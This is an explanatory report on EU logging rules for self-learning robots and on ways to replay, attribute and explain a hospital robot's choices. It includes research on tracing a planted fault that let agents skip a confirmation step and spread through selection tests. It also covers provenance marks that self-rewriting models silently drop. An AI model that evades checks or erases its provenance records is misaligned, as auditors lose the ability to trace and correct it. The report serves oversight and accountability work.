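The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. Its definition of machinery is broad enough to cover a delivery robot. Its requirements on records are in Annex III, and some apply only to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy.

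Section 1.1.6 requires such a machine, where relevant, to tell operators about its planned actions in a comprehensible way, including "what it is going to do and why". The rule covers only planned actions and does not give anyone a right to an explanation afterwards. Operators include the people who run, clean, move or repair the machine, so a nurse who sends the robot on its way would probably count, but a patient who meets it in the corridor would not.

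Section 1.1.9 requires any machine to identify the software it needs to operate safely and to make that information easily accessible at all times. The machine must also collect evidence of interventions in its software and of changes to the software or its configuration. Manufacturers must protect software and data that are critical for compliance against accidental or intentional corruption. The wording is broad enough to include corruption by the machine itself.

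Section 1.2.1 sets two retention periods. For any machine, a tracing log must cover interventions and the versions of safety software uploaded after the machine went on sale or into service, and it must run for five years after each upload. A self-evolving machine must also record data on how its safety software makes decisions, and this data must be kept for one year after collection. Both records are "exclusively" for showing a national authority, on reasoned request, that the machine complies.

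The word "exclusively" gives staff some protection against managers using the log to monitor them. It also means the nurse can't rely on this law to see the log, and a manufacturer might hesitate to use the data to answer her. A hospital that wants explanations should therefore ask for a separate log in its contract.

### Gaps in the required records

The most important gap for the delivery robot is that section 1.2.1 covers only safety decisions. The shield that keeps the robot 45 cm from people has a safety function because it reduces a risk. The route planner chooses the quicker corridor, which ordinarily isn't a safety function. A manufacturer could therefore keep every record the law requires and still have no record of why the robot took corridor B.

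The two retention periods don't match either. Suppose the manufacturer uploads new shield software in March 2027 and the robot injures someone in April 2027. By 2029, the log would still show which version was running, but the data on the robot's decision could have expired. If the same software were still in use in April 2032, the log entry for its upload could have expired in March, while data on April's decisions would have to be kept until 2033. The Regulation also refers to a log of versions and doesn't clearly require working copies of the software. A version number and a date might satisfy it, but they aren't enough to run the software again.

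It is also unclear whether a change that the robot makes itself counts as an upload. A new stopping distance sent by the manufacturer plainly does, but if the shield works out the same distance from its own experience, no file arrives from outside, and it is unclear from section 1.2.1 whether the five-year log must include the change. Section 1.1.9 fits better because it covers modifications from any source, but it sets no retention period. Section 1.2.1 also prohibits changes to settings or rules that could lead to hazardous situations, including changes that the machine generates as it learns. An authority could hardly check compliance with that ban without a record of the changes.

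Official guidance is arriving in parts. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, on 5 November 2026 the Commission's expert group endorsed a guide chapter on section 1.1.9 and parts of 1.2.1, including the rule on the five-year log. In October, the drafters of the chapter on AI safety functions had not yet fully approved it. Draft minutes in the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) confirm that the guide will not be binding and give October 2026 as the target for publishing EN 50742, a technical standard for both sections. The draft standard covers logging, evidence collection and the tracing log, according to iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* (2026).

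It is also unclear which machines are "self-evolving". The Regulation contains no explicit technical definition, as the certification company Intertek points out in *Self-evolving behaviour in machinery* (2025). Intertek reads the phrase broadly, so that a model whose parameters never change after deployment may still count if its training lets it respond flexibly to new inputs. On that reading, the one-year rule could apply to a robot with a frozen vision-language-action model. The ordinary meaning of "evolving" seems narrower, and Intertek has some interest in a broad reading because it sells certification. A manufacturer that is unsure can avoid the question by keeping the data anyway.

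### The AI Act and planned changes

Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (Article 12), and providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months (Article 19). A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the rules (Article 43(4)). For a system that keeps learning, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the documents for the first assessment.

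These articles no longer apply directly to AI in machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery to a part of the AI Act's list where only a few of the Act's provisions apply. The Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The AI Act's high-risk rules start on the same date for AI in other listed products, and on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as some forms of biometric identification. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from the French occupational risk organisation EUROGIP, describes the change as a reorganisation of the obligations whose effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

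The additions must reflect Articles 12 and 19, so manufacturers can expect further logging rules. Article 43 is not on the list, but the European Union's Machinery Regulation has a similar concept. It defines a substantial modification as one that the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan, that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that requires certain new protective measures. Learning that the manufacturer planned therefore doesn't count. If unplanned learning met the definition, it would be hard to say who was responsible, because the Regulation gives the manufacturer's duties to the person who carries out the modification, and a robot is not a person.

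A manufacturer can't describe every possible version of the robot in advance, but it can plan limits, for example that estimates will stay between 30 and 300 seconds and that the robot will never alter its shield. A plan such as "The robot will learn better routes" is too vague to check. The Regulation gives the manufacturer a reason to be specific, because its risk assessment must cover hazards it can foresee from the machine's intended evolution. With a record of every modification, an authority could compare the modified robot with the manufacturer's plan.

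## Rebuilding the earlier robot and tracing the choice to a change

An engineer who has a copy of every version of the robot and a record of every choice can run an old version on recorded inputs, which is called *replay*. Replay lets her check whether the record is complete and then look for the modification that led the robot to choose as it did.

### Running the old version again

On the trip in May, version 57 of the delivery robot chose corridor B, estimating 85 seconds for A and 80 for B. To replay that choice, the engineer loads version 57 into a copy of the robot's software that has no connection to motors, doors or the hospital's messages, so that the replay doesn't unlock a door or tell ward 6 to expect a delivery. She restores the internal state, including that of the random number generator, and feeds in the recorded inputs with their original order and timing. If the robot queried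 a language model, she supplies the saved reply.

The copy should take corridor B with estimates of 85 and 80. If it took B with estimates of 95 and 80, the choice would match but something in the record would be wrong. ActiveGraph, Nakajima's log-based program for software agents, has a strict mode for this kind of check. It runs the agent's rules again, compares each new event with the recorded one, and stops at the first difference. For example, a rule that reads the clock directly will work normally the first time but fail the strict replay.

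A successful replay of this kind shows that everything except the language model's reply follows from the record. The program supplies the saved reply, so the replay doesn't show that the model would give the same one again. To find out how typical the reply was, the engineer has to send the request to the model again, preferably many times.

Once the choice recurs, she can run the factory version on the same inputs. If the factory version also takes B, the robot would have made this choice without learning anything. If it takes A, she can test the versions in between, or undo individual modifications in version 57.

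ActiveGraph reduces the work with *forks*, which copy the log up to a chosen event and then continue separately. An engineer who changes a setting at step 150 of a 200-step run therefore doesn't have to rerun the first 149 steps. But if the change alters a request to the language model, no saved reply matches it and the model has to generate a new one, which reintroduces randomness. Nakajima suggests using forks to compare an agent with and without a proposed self-modification, but hasn't tested this.

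### When the replay fails

If nobody saved the state of the random number generator, a single replay proves little. The engineer can run version 57 a hundred times instead. If it takes B in 98 runs, the choice was typical of that version. If it takes B in only two, the trip in May may have been a rare random trial, or the record may lack something that mattered. She then has to compare versions by how often each takes B. Giving both versions the same random numbers helps, but only while they use them in the same order.

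A missing input is easier to handle if it has few possible values. Suppose the log lacks the reading from the door to corridor A. The engineer can replay the choice with the door open and with it shut. If the robot takes B both times, the missing reading didn't affect the choice. If it takes B only with the door shut, the sensor probably read "shut". That inference assumes nothing else is missing, so she should check the building's door records before she tells the nurse. She can't try every camera image, so for a lost image she has to use similar ones from other trips and accept a less certain answer.

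Recorded inputs also stop being useful once the replayed robot moves differently from the real one. If the robot chooses its whole route at the pharmacy door, the recorded inputs cover that one choice. But if it decides again at each junction and an older version turns left where version 57 turned right, the log has no images from the left corridor. The engineer then needs a simulator or a re-enactment in the real building.

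Nguyen and colleagues' simulator, GaussGym, can turn phone scans of a place into a photorealistic replica, so rebuilding a hospital corridor need not be a huge project. The simulated robot also has to match the real one as it was at the time, so an engineer reconstructing a trip from May needs that month's data on wheel wear and sensor calibration.

She should run version 57 in the simulator first. If it doesn't behave as the real robot did, she has little reason to trust the simulator's results for the other versions.

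### Finding the switch in three replays

An example with a shorter history and illustrative figures shows how the search for the modification that changed a choice works, and how it can go wrong. The factory version of the delivery robot estimates 60 seconds for corridor A and 80 for corridor B, so it chooses A. After eight modifications, the robot chooses B.

After a trip through A took 90 seconds, modification 3 raised the estimate for A from 60 seconds to 75. On one occasion staff sent the robot through B instead. That trip took only 60 seconds, and modification 6 lowered the estimate for B from 80 seconds to 70. The other six modifications concerned things like where the robot parks. To keep the example simple, all other trips took exactly as long as the robot had estimated.

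| Version replayed | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory version | 60 s | 80 s | A |
| All eight modifications | 75 s | 70 s | B |
| All except modification 3 | 60 s | 70 s | A |
| All except modification 6 | 75 s | 80 s | A |

Programmers often use *binary search* to find the change that broke a program. They test the version halfway through the history, keep the half in which the behaviour switches, and repeat. Here, the version after modification 4 takes A, the one after modification 6 takes B, and the one after modification 5 takes A, so three replays identify modification 6. A history of a thousand modifications would need about ten.

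The engineer now knows when the robot switched, but only part of the reason. If she tells the nurse that a quick trip made B look better, she leaves out the slow trip through A. Without that slow trip, the robot would compare 60 seconds for A with 70 for B and still take A. If the two trips had happened in the opposite order, the search would have identified the change to A's estimate instead, even though the robot would have ended up with the same two estimates.

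Binary search can also identify a modification that no longer matters, because it assumes that the choice switched only once. Suppose the robot switches from A to B at modification 2, back to A at modification 5, and to B again at modification 7. The search tests version 4 and gets B, then version 2 and gets B, then version 1 and gets A. It therefore identifies modification 2, even though modification 5 reversed its effect. Replaying all seven intermediate versions would reveal the mistake, and is the better choice for a history this short.

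The robot's choices can also vary by chance, and one untypical replay sends the search into the wrong half of the history. If each replay has a 5% chance of giving an untypical choice, a search that tests three versions once each has about a 14% chance of being misled. Running each version three times and taking the majority choice reduces that to about 2%.

### Dividing the credit

Undoing each modification separately takes eight replays and gives a better answer than the binary search. As the table shows, undoing either modification 3 or modification 6 restores the choice of corridor A. Undoing any of the other six makes no difference.

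The usual way to put a number on each modification's contribution is the *Shapley value*, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members. The engineer starts with the factory version and adds the eight modifications in some order, giving one point to the modification that switches the choice from A to B. She does this for all 40,320 possible orders and averages each modification's points. The point always goes to whichever of modifications 3 and 6 is added later. Each is later in half of the orders, so each has a value of ½, and the other six have 0.

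In symbols, let N be the set of all n modifications. Let v(S) be 1 if the factory version with only the modifications in S takes corridor B, and 0 if it takes A. The Shapley value of modification i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of modifications in S. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second is 1 if adding i switches the choice to B, −1 if it switches the choice back to A, and 0 if it does nothing. The values always add up to the total change, which is 1 here.

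An exact calculation requires replaying the robot's choice with every combination of modifications. Eight modifications require 256 replays, but thirty require over a billion, so in practice engineers average over a random sample of orders of applying the modifications.

Two changes can each get a value of ½ when both were needed to change the route, and also when one alone was enough. The two estimates were both needed, so undoing one of them restores the choice of A. The earlier notes about beds and floor-cleaning in corridor A also get ½ each, but deleting one changes nothing because the other is enough to send the robot down B. The engineer needs the results of removing each change on its own to tell these cases apart. The nurse will learn more from "it took both trips to change the route" than from "each trip was 50% responsible".

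Undoing a modification can also be ambiguous. Suppose a 90-second trip raises the estimate for A from 60 to 75, and an 85-second trip then raises it to 80, while the estimate for B is 78. The robot now prefers B. To undo the 90-second trip, the engineer could leave the later estimate at 80, and the robot would still take B. Or she could recalculate the later update from 60, which gives 72.5, and the robot would take A. Recalculating comes closer to what would have happened without the slow trip, provided that the robot would have made the same later trips anyway. Some combinations of modifications can't be built, such as one that keeps an edit to a skill but removes the modification that added the skill.

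### Tracing a change to another robot

In a fleet, the modification may have started in another robot. Robot 12's note about avoiding corridor A might have come from robot 9, which had reworded a note from robot 7. If the provenance records are intact, the engineer can look this up. Otherwise she has to work it out from the stored versions.

In *Origin Attribution for Unsafe Behavior in Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Yu and Cui (2026) tested how well unsafe behavior can be traced to the change that introduced it, using software agents rather than robots. In each scenario, three to seven agents evolved their own programs for routing requests. A language model proposed the revisions, and the agents could copy functions from one another. The researchers planted a fault in a chosen version of one agent, which let a certain kind of request skip a confirmation step. Programs with the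 fault still passed the tests that the agents used to select programs, so the fault could spread.

Yu and Cui recorded every transfer of code but hid these records from the methods they were testing. The methods received only the archived programs, their timestamps, and a test for the fault. In some scenarios the agents rewrote the copied code or passed it through intermediaries, and in some an unrelated agent had developed the same fault earlier. The fault came from another agent in 135 of the 158 cases and arose in the agent under investigation in the other 23. A method had to name the exact agent and version that the fault came from or, if there was no outside source, report that.

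The most accurate method begins with the earliest faulty version of the agent under investigation. It replaces the relevant function with another agent's, then runs the program on the fault test and 23 other inputs. The other agent counts as a possible source only if the program behaves the same on all of them. The method picks the earliest match and repeats the search from that agent to see whether the fault came from an even earlier one.

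| Method | Exactly right |
|---|---|
| Match overall behaviour, then search again from the source found | 96.8% |
| Match overall behaviour against every stored version, without searching again | 77.2% |
| Find each agent's first faulty version by binary search and pick the earliest | 42.4% |
| Find each agent's first faulty version by checking all of them and pick the earliest | 42.4% |
| Swap in the most similar code and check only whether the fault recurs | 26.6% |
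| Compare the text of the programs | 20.9% |

Binary search and the full check did equally well overall, so the shortcuts in binary search were not the main problem. Both methods pick the first agent that had the fault, but that agent may have had nothing to do with the others. Matching against every version failed mainly when the code had passed through an intermediary, because the method stopped at the intermediary.

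Yu and Cui refined their method on these same scenarios, so the 96.8% may overstate its accuracy. But the method also got all 34 cases right in a new set, where exhaustive matching got 22, and it got nine of 11 right with two other kinds of fault. Each case had a single planted origin, so the results don't cover a choice like the delivery robot's, which depended on two modifications.

The method fails when the true source is missing. After Yu and Cui removed the source agent's archive, the method was wrong in all 135 cases: it named another agent in 128 and reported that there was no outside source in the other seven. If the hospital had returned robot 7 to the manufacturer along with its stored versions, the engineer would probably conclude that the note came from robot 9, and she would have no way to tell from the result that this was wrong.

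### Marks inside the robot's own files

One precaution would be to put a mark of origin in the note itself, so that every copy carried it, but a self-modifying robot may rewrite the note. In *What Survives Self-Evolution*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often such marks survive, also in software agents. They studied plagiarism, in which somebody copies the instructions and tool code around a language model and has an automatic system improve them. A language model rewrites the files and the system keeps the rewrites that score better, so the mark can be lost without anyone trying to remove it.

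A published watermark hidden in the wording of the instructions did not survive in any of 12 copies. Another, AgentMark, survived in five of 12 as released, and in nine of 12 when Li and colleagues put its code in the agent's tool file. They then designed their own mark for an agent that looks for objects in simulated homes. The agent has a table of likely places for each object, and a secret key determines the order of places that are about equally likely. Anyone with the key can detect the mark by watching where the agent looks first. Li and colleagues detected it in 62 of 76 copies in which the system had rewritten the file.

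Whether the marked order survived depended mostly on which model did the rewriting. With one of the systems, Llama 3.3 70B preserved 99.9% of the order in each rewrite, while gpt-oss-120b preserved 0.2%. gpt-oss-120b tended to replace most of the table with a remark that it was the same as the original, and the system saved the shortened file. Qwen3.6 often deleted tables that looked arbitrary. Adding a comment that truthfully described the table's origin reduced its losses from 52.5% to 23.3% for one form of the table. But when the researchers asked Qwen3.6 for more general code, it dropped the table in at least 75% of its rewrites.

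A robot that tidies its own notes could similarly delete the words "copied from robot 7", so any mark in the robot's files is only a backup for the protected log.

### What the log leaves to witnesses

Replay can show what the robot would have done, but an accident also depends on what people did. Winfield (2022) wrote that he had long been puzzled by how little research there was on investigating robot accidents. He and colleagues in the RoboTIPS project staged mock accidents to test the ethical black box and the investigation process. *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics* (Webb, Dumitru and colleagues, 2021) describes the black box's data as another form of witness testimony, to be weighed alongside what people and experts report.

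*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes the most fully documented exercise, which took place in February 2024. Volunteers played a warehouse worker called Paul, his co-worker Mike, a second supervisor, a senior manager and a paramedic, and a member of the research team played the manufacturer's expert. Paul wore a powered exoskeleton on his arms, and only he knew the whole scenario beforehand. Two more volunteers, led by a professor with expertise in accident investigation, arrived afterwards. They inspected the scene, interviewed everyone and then examined the log, which held 12 measurements for each second.

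The interviews revealed two accidents. Paul and Mike had quarrelled, and Mike had fallen and hurt his back. Paul then kept lifting boxes without a supervisor, against his manager's advice, and a box fell on his face.

The investigators used the log to answer the main technical question about the falling box. All the measurements dropped to zero when the box fell, which they took as clear evidence that the exoskeleton had lost power. The organisers had in fact disconnected it as part of the scenario. But a later discussion brought out that a failed recorder could produce the same zeros, and the team recommended a regular "heartbeat" signal to show that the robot is on and working. The investigators also couldn't establish from the log that Paul had ignored advice to stop.

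It remained unclear whether Paul had pushed Mike. Mike said he had, and Paul denied it. The log showed no arm movement at the time, which supported Paul's denial, but because of a fault it had not recorded the signals from his muscles. It also held only one measurement a second, so it could have missed a shove.

The investigators later thought they should have read the log before the interviews so they could ask more precise questions. They also saw a danger in reading it first, because a log can be persuasive while recording only part of what happened. They found the data hard to interpret and wanted a tool to play it back as an animation.

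RoboTIPS (2025) briefly describes two other exercises on its website. In July 2022, five volunteers acted out an accident with Pepper, a humanoid care robot, and two investigators correctly worked out the robot's part in it. In June 2023, investigators looked into a girl's distress over a robot dog whose behaviour had changed because of a software virus. The team staged only the investigation, partly for ethical reasons, and the investigators used testimony and the log to find the cause.

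Pepper followed a predefined program, and the changes in the robot dog came from outside. None of these accounts describes investigators restoring an earlier version or working out which of a robot's own modifications mattered. Nguyen and colleagues judge that there is no agreed way to audit such a change after the fact. An audit would need a record of what changed and how it affected the robot. Safety standards are written for robots whose behaviour is fixed at certification, and provide no clear way to recertify a robot as it changes. Until they do, a hospital and the manufacturer would have to agree before the first delivery on who will replay a disputed choice and which versions to test.

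## Explaining a choice by comparing it with its alternatives

After its eight modifications, the delivery robot in the replay example estimates 75 seconds for corridor A and 70 for corridor B, so it takes B. If a nurse asks why, the engineer can say that the robot estimated B would be 5 seconds faster, and that it would have taken A if its estimate for A had been more than 5 seconds lower.

Nothing else affected the selection, so this explains the choice. It doesn't explain why the robot's estimates changed from their factory values of 60 seconds for A and 80 for B. To explain that, the engineer needs the history she recovered by replay, which includes a slow 90-second trip through A and a quick 60-second trip through B. With the halfway updating rule, the robot would still have taken A if the trip through A had lasted less than 80 seconds, or if the trip through B had lasted more than 70.

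A full answer therefore compares the alternatives as the robot estimated them and traces how it arrived at those estimates. The comparison is enough if the nurse only wants to know how close the decision was. If she wants the robot to use corridor A again, she also needs the history to find out what slowed it down there. Most existing methods provide only the comparison.

### Why B rather than what?

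The question "why did the robot take corridor B?" has many true answers: Ward 6 had ordered medicine, the battery was charged, and the door to B was open. A nurse who asks "why B rather than A?" doesn't need to hear about the order or the battery, because they would have been the same for A. Researchers call the action the robot took the *fact* and the alternative the *foil*. A *contrastive explanation* covers only the differences between them.

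*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) uses the foil, the alternative that the agent's choice is compared with, to filter what goes into an explanation. The method works on belief-desire-intention (BDI) programs, in which programmers write down an agent's goals, the ways to reach each goal, and the conditions under which each way can be used. These form a tree, with the main goal at the top and single actions at the bottom.

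In his example, an agent's goal is to get coffee. The kitchen has free but poor coffee and requires a staff card, either the agent's own or a colleague's. A colleague, Ann, has better coffee in her office, if she is in. A shop sells good coffee, if the agent has money. The agent fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen.

To explain why the agent fetched its own card, the program collects the goals above that action in the tree, the conditions that made the action possible or ruled out others, and the agent's preferences among the remaining options. This gives six factors: the agent's goal was to get kitchen coffee, it had its own card, a staff card was available, Ann was out, it preferred its own card to a colleague's, and it preferred the kitchen to the shop.

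If someone asks why the agent fetched its own card rather than a colleague's, the program drops every goal and condition that applies equally to both actions. It also drops the conditions for earlier actions, assuming the person would have asked about those if they had been surprising. The only two factors left are that the agent had its own card and preferred to use it. If the person doesn't name an alternative, the program considers every action the agent could have taken instead and keeps a factor if it matters for any of them.

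Winikoff compared the lengths of full and contrastive explanations on 1,000 randomly generated trees. The median length of the contrastive explanations stopped growing once the full explanation had more than about ten factors. But a contrastive explanation can leave out something the listener needs. In one of his scenarios, a robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the alternative was to flip it by throwing it. The pancake had to be ready to flip in both cases, so the contrastive explanation didn't mention that it was ready. Winikoff suggests letting people name the alternative themselves.

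His explanations end at preferences, which is reasonable when a programmer set them. But a self-modifying robot may have learned its preference recently, so a nurse who is told "it preferred its own card" would next ask why it has that preference.

### Rules that the robot learned itself

A robot that plans with logical rules can look up the rule that made an action necessary or impossible. *Axiom Learning and Belief Tracing for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics* (Mota and Sridharan, 2020) applies this approach to a Baxter, a two-armed robot that rearranged objects on a table. One of the robot's rules forbids picking up an object that is underneath another.

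Suppose somebody asks the robot why it picked up the blue block. The robot goes through the later actions in its plan, looks for a rule that would have prevented one of them, and checks whether picking up the blue block removed the obstacle. It answers that it had to pick up the orange block, which was below the blue one. To explain why it didn't do something, the robot looks for a rule that forbade the action under the conditions at the time. For example, it didn't put a block on the tennis ball because the ball has an irregular surface.

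To answer questions about its beliefs, the robot uses *belief tracing*. It finds the rules that have the belief as their conclusion and keeps those whose conditions it also believed at that moment. It then traces each of these conditions in the same way until no further rule applies, typically at something it observed. The answer is the chain from the belief down to the observation.

This robot also learns new rules. When an action has an unexpected result, the robot simulates the action from many starting positions and notes where the mismatch recurs. It then fits a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that separates those positions from the rest. It turns the well-supported branches into candidate rules and tests them on new examples. Rules that the robot neither uses nor relearns weaken over time, and it eventually deletes them.

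Mota and Sridharan asked a robot 400 questions about real scenes, with and without some of its learned rules. Its answers to "why?" questions contained 65% of the facts they should have without those rules and 94% with them. For "why not?" questions, the share rose from 69% to 100%, though a few answers now included facts that didn't belong. These rules, like RoboFoundry's edits, made the robot easier to explain, though some improvement was to be expected because a robot can hardly cite a rule it lacks.

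Newly learned rules can also produce false explanations of old choices. In one of the published dialogues, the robot can't explain why it believed a white block was on a green can until it learns that putting one object on another leaves it there. It then uses the new rule to answer correctly, which is harmless for a belief about blocks. But suppose the delivery robot learns on Thursday that beds fill corridor A at nine o'clock, and a nurse asks about Tuesday's trip. The robot could cite the new rule as its reason for avoiding A, but it didn't have that reason on Tuesday. The tracing should use only the rules in Tuesday's version, including any that the robot has since deleted.

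### Adding up the advice

*WHY* (Korpan, Epstein and colleagues, 2017) explains the choices of SemaFORR, a navigation program that picks a robot's next turn or forward move. SemaFORR first applies a few fixed rules, such as heading for a target in plain sight. If several actions remain, eleven small procedures called advisors each rate every remaining action from 0 to 10 on a single criterion, such as getting close to the target. The robot takes the action with the highest total and breaks ties at random. Six of the advisors use a spatial model that the robot learns as it travels, so its choices depend on its history.

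The ratings are hard to compare directly, because one advisor may rate nearly everything highly. The explanation program, WHY, therefore measures how far an advisor's rating of an action stands out from its ratings of the others:

tᵢₖ = (cᵢₖ − c̄ᵢ) / σᵢ

Here cᵢₖ is advisor i's rating of action k, c̄ᵢ is the average of that advisor's ratings in the current situation, and σᵢ is the standard deviation of those ratings. The advisor supports the action if t is positive and opposes it if t is negative. The table shows a worked example from Korpan and colleagues with four advisors and four actions.

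| Advisor's ground | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 | t for action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get close to the target | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1.49 |
| Keep away from obstacles | 0 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 0.71 |
| Head for well-travelled places | 2 | 0 | 10 | 2 | −0.34 |
| Go somewhere unfamiliar | 3 | 10 | 1 | 0 | −0.78 |
| Total | 5 | 19 | 21 | 22 | |

The robot takes action 4, a long move forward. WHY leaves out advisors whose t is between −0.75 and 0.75, and turns each remaining advisor's t into a phrase such as "want" or "really don't want". The resulting explanation is that the robot moved forward a lot to get close to the target, although it didn't want to go somewhere it had already been.

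WHY's explanation is easy to follow, but the table shows that it omits the obstacle advisor, which decided the choice. Without that advisor, actions 3 and 4 would have tied at 12 points and the robot would have picked between them at random. The explanation does mention the advisor for unfamiliar places, but action 4 would still have won without it, by 22 to 20. The mismatch arises because the robot adds up raw ratings, while WHY bases its explanations on standardised ones.

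To explain why the robot didn't take action 2, WHY subtracts each advisor's t for action 2 from its t for action 4 and mentions only differences larger than 1 in either direction. The target advisor favours action 4 by 1.92, and the advisor for unfamiliar places favours action 2 by 2.22. WHY's explanation is that action 2 would have led somewhere new, but the robot felt slightly more strongly about action 4 because it led closer to the target.

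WHY also reports how sure the robot is, based partly on whether the advisors agree. To measure agreement, it computes 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of the available points that the action received, here 22 out of 40. Values near 0.5 count as conflict, but four advisors that all rate an action 5 produce the same value as two that rate it 10 and two that rate it 0. By this measure, the advisors disagreed on 67% of the decisions that reached them, though on some of those they may all have given middling ratings.

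In a simulated office of 60 by 90 metres, WHY took less than 3 milliseconds on average to produce an explanation. A robot could therefore explain every move in real time and store the explanations.

### Splitting one score into several

A robot trained by reinforcement learning often has one action value for each action, written Q(s, a), which estimates the total reward it can expect after taking action a in situation s. If designers reward the robot for several things at once, that single number hides the trade-off between them. *Reward decomposition* keeps them apart. As *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) describes it, the designers split the reward into components, and the robot learns a separate action value for each one:

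Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a), summed over the components c

To illustrate, suppose a delivery robot of this kind predicts penalties for corridor A of 75 points for time, 4 for disturbing patients and 6 for battery use, a total of 85. For corridor B it predicts 70, 8 and 4, a total of 82, so it takes B. B is better by 5 points on time and 2 on battery use, and worse by 4 on disturbance. The time advantage alone outweighs the extra disturbance, so the engineer can leave out the battery and tell the nurse that B saved enough time to make up for disturbing more patients. Researchers call such a shortened account a minimal sufficient explanation.

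The designers have to split the reward into components before the robot learns. If a neural network estimates each component's value, the nurse learns that disturbance counted for 8 points but not why the robot expected so much disturbance. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) describes a language model that can access these values and put them into words. Somebody would still need to check its description against the values.

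*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and Inam, 2025) describes a method that learns the expected outcome one step after an action, two steps after it, and so on, including for actions that the policy would not choose. If the robot used this method, an engineer could show the nurse that the two routes look equally good until the third junction, where the robot predicts it would lose the 5 seconds in corridor A.

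### Whether A would really have been quicker

The robot would have taken route A if its estimate of the travel time had been lower. This tells the engineer how the robot chooses, but not whether A would have been quicker that morning, which depends on the corridor. To work that out, the engineer needs a causal model, a representation of what affects what in the building.

Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026), in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, review robots that recognise gaps in their knowledge and fill them. They organise the work by the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal reasoning:

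- Seeing, P(y | x), is the probability of y in cases where x was observed.
- Doing, P(y | do(x), z), is the probability of y if the robot brings x about and observes z.
- Imagining, P(yₓ | x′, y′), is the probability that x would have led to y, given that x′ and y′ are what happened.

Suppose the delivery robot uses corridor B mainly on busy mornings, when every corridor is slow. Its log will show slow trips through B, and a robot that relied only on patterns in this log would conclude that B is a slow corridor. To predict what will happen if it takes B on a quiet afternoon, the robot has to separate the effect of the corridor from the effect of the crowd. To judge whether corridor A would have been quicker this morning, it also has to use what is known about this morning, such as the fact that a porter left a bed in A at 8:50.

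Marfil and colleagues list nine approaches to explanation in robots, placing six at the level of doing and three at the level of imagining. They also place the question "why did I do this instead of that?" at the level of imagining. This seems too demanding for a robot that estimated both options before it chose, since it can answer by comparing two stored numbers. Winikoff distinguishes more clearly between contrastive questions, which are about something the agent did, and *counterfactual* questions, which are hypotheticals about something it didn't do.

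### Searching for a situation that changes the choice

An engineer with two estimates can subtract one from the other to find the 5-second margin. If the policy is a neural network with dozens of inputs, she has to search for a situation close to the real one in which the policy would have chosen differently. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) presents EARL, a software library with four methods for finding such situations.

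Gajcin and colleagues tested it on a simulated bike-sharing system with five stations, modelled on New York's. The policy receives 38 numbers, such as the bikes at each station and the weather, and decides how many bikes to move, from which station and to which. It loses 100 points for each bike a customer wanted but couldn't get, and 0.01 points for each bike moved. From 306 situations that came up in a run, they picked 100 in which the best and worst actions differed greatly, and used each method to look for a situation that would have changed the policy's action.

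One method, GANterfactual-RL, sorts a data set of situations by the action the policy took in each, then trains a network to convert a situation from one group into a realistic one from another. A second network learns to distinguish the converted situations from real ones, which pushes the first to make its conversions more realistic.

The other three methods are versions of RACCER and search in the simulator. They favor situations that the system can reach in few actions, by a path the policy is likely to follow, and without relying on luck. The basic version explores a tree of possible future actions. RACCER-Advance also searches forward from the present, but with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects the most promising sequences of actions. RACCER-Rewind goes back several steps and searches for different past actions that would have led to a different decision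 now.

| Method | Time per explanation | Plausible results | Share of inputs changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | Under 1 millisecond, after about 14 hours of training | 82% | 69% |
| RACCER, tree search | 191 seconds | 100% | 31% |
| RACCER-Advance | 35 seconds | 100% | 57% |
| RACCER-Rewind | 71 seconds | 100% | 59% |

All four methods found an answer for 99% of the situations. A result counted as "plausible" if it broke none of three rules, such as the rule that a station can't hold more bikes than it has room for. The RACCER methods' 100% plausibility is expected, because they only visit situations that the simulator can produce. Nearly a fifth of GANterfactual-RL's results described something impossible, and a person would have to filter these out before showing the results to anybody.

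The last column is more worrying for anyone who wants to explain something to a nurse, because even the tree search changed 31% of the inputs on average, or about 12 of the 38 numbers. "It would have acted differently if these twelve things had been different" is true but hard to use. The methods also didn't have to answer "why not A?" for a specific alternative, because any change of action counted, presumably even moving nine bikes instead of ten. Gajcin and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet tested whether the explanations help people.

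Gajcin and colleagues trained the policy before explaining it, so it stayed the same throughout. If a robot keeps learning, the generator's 14 hours of training must be repeated, because the data set records what an earlier policy did. At 35 seconds per search, RACCER-Advance could produce about 1,400 explanations in that time. A robot that changes after every trip will never need that many explanations of one version, so searching is the better choice despite the wait. The search needs a simulator that the engineer can set to any intermediate situation, and Gajcin and colleagues had to add that ability to theirs.

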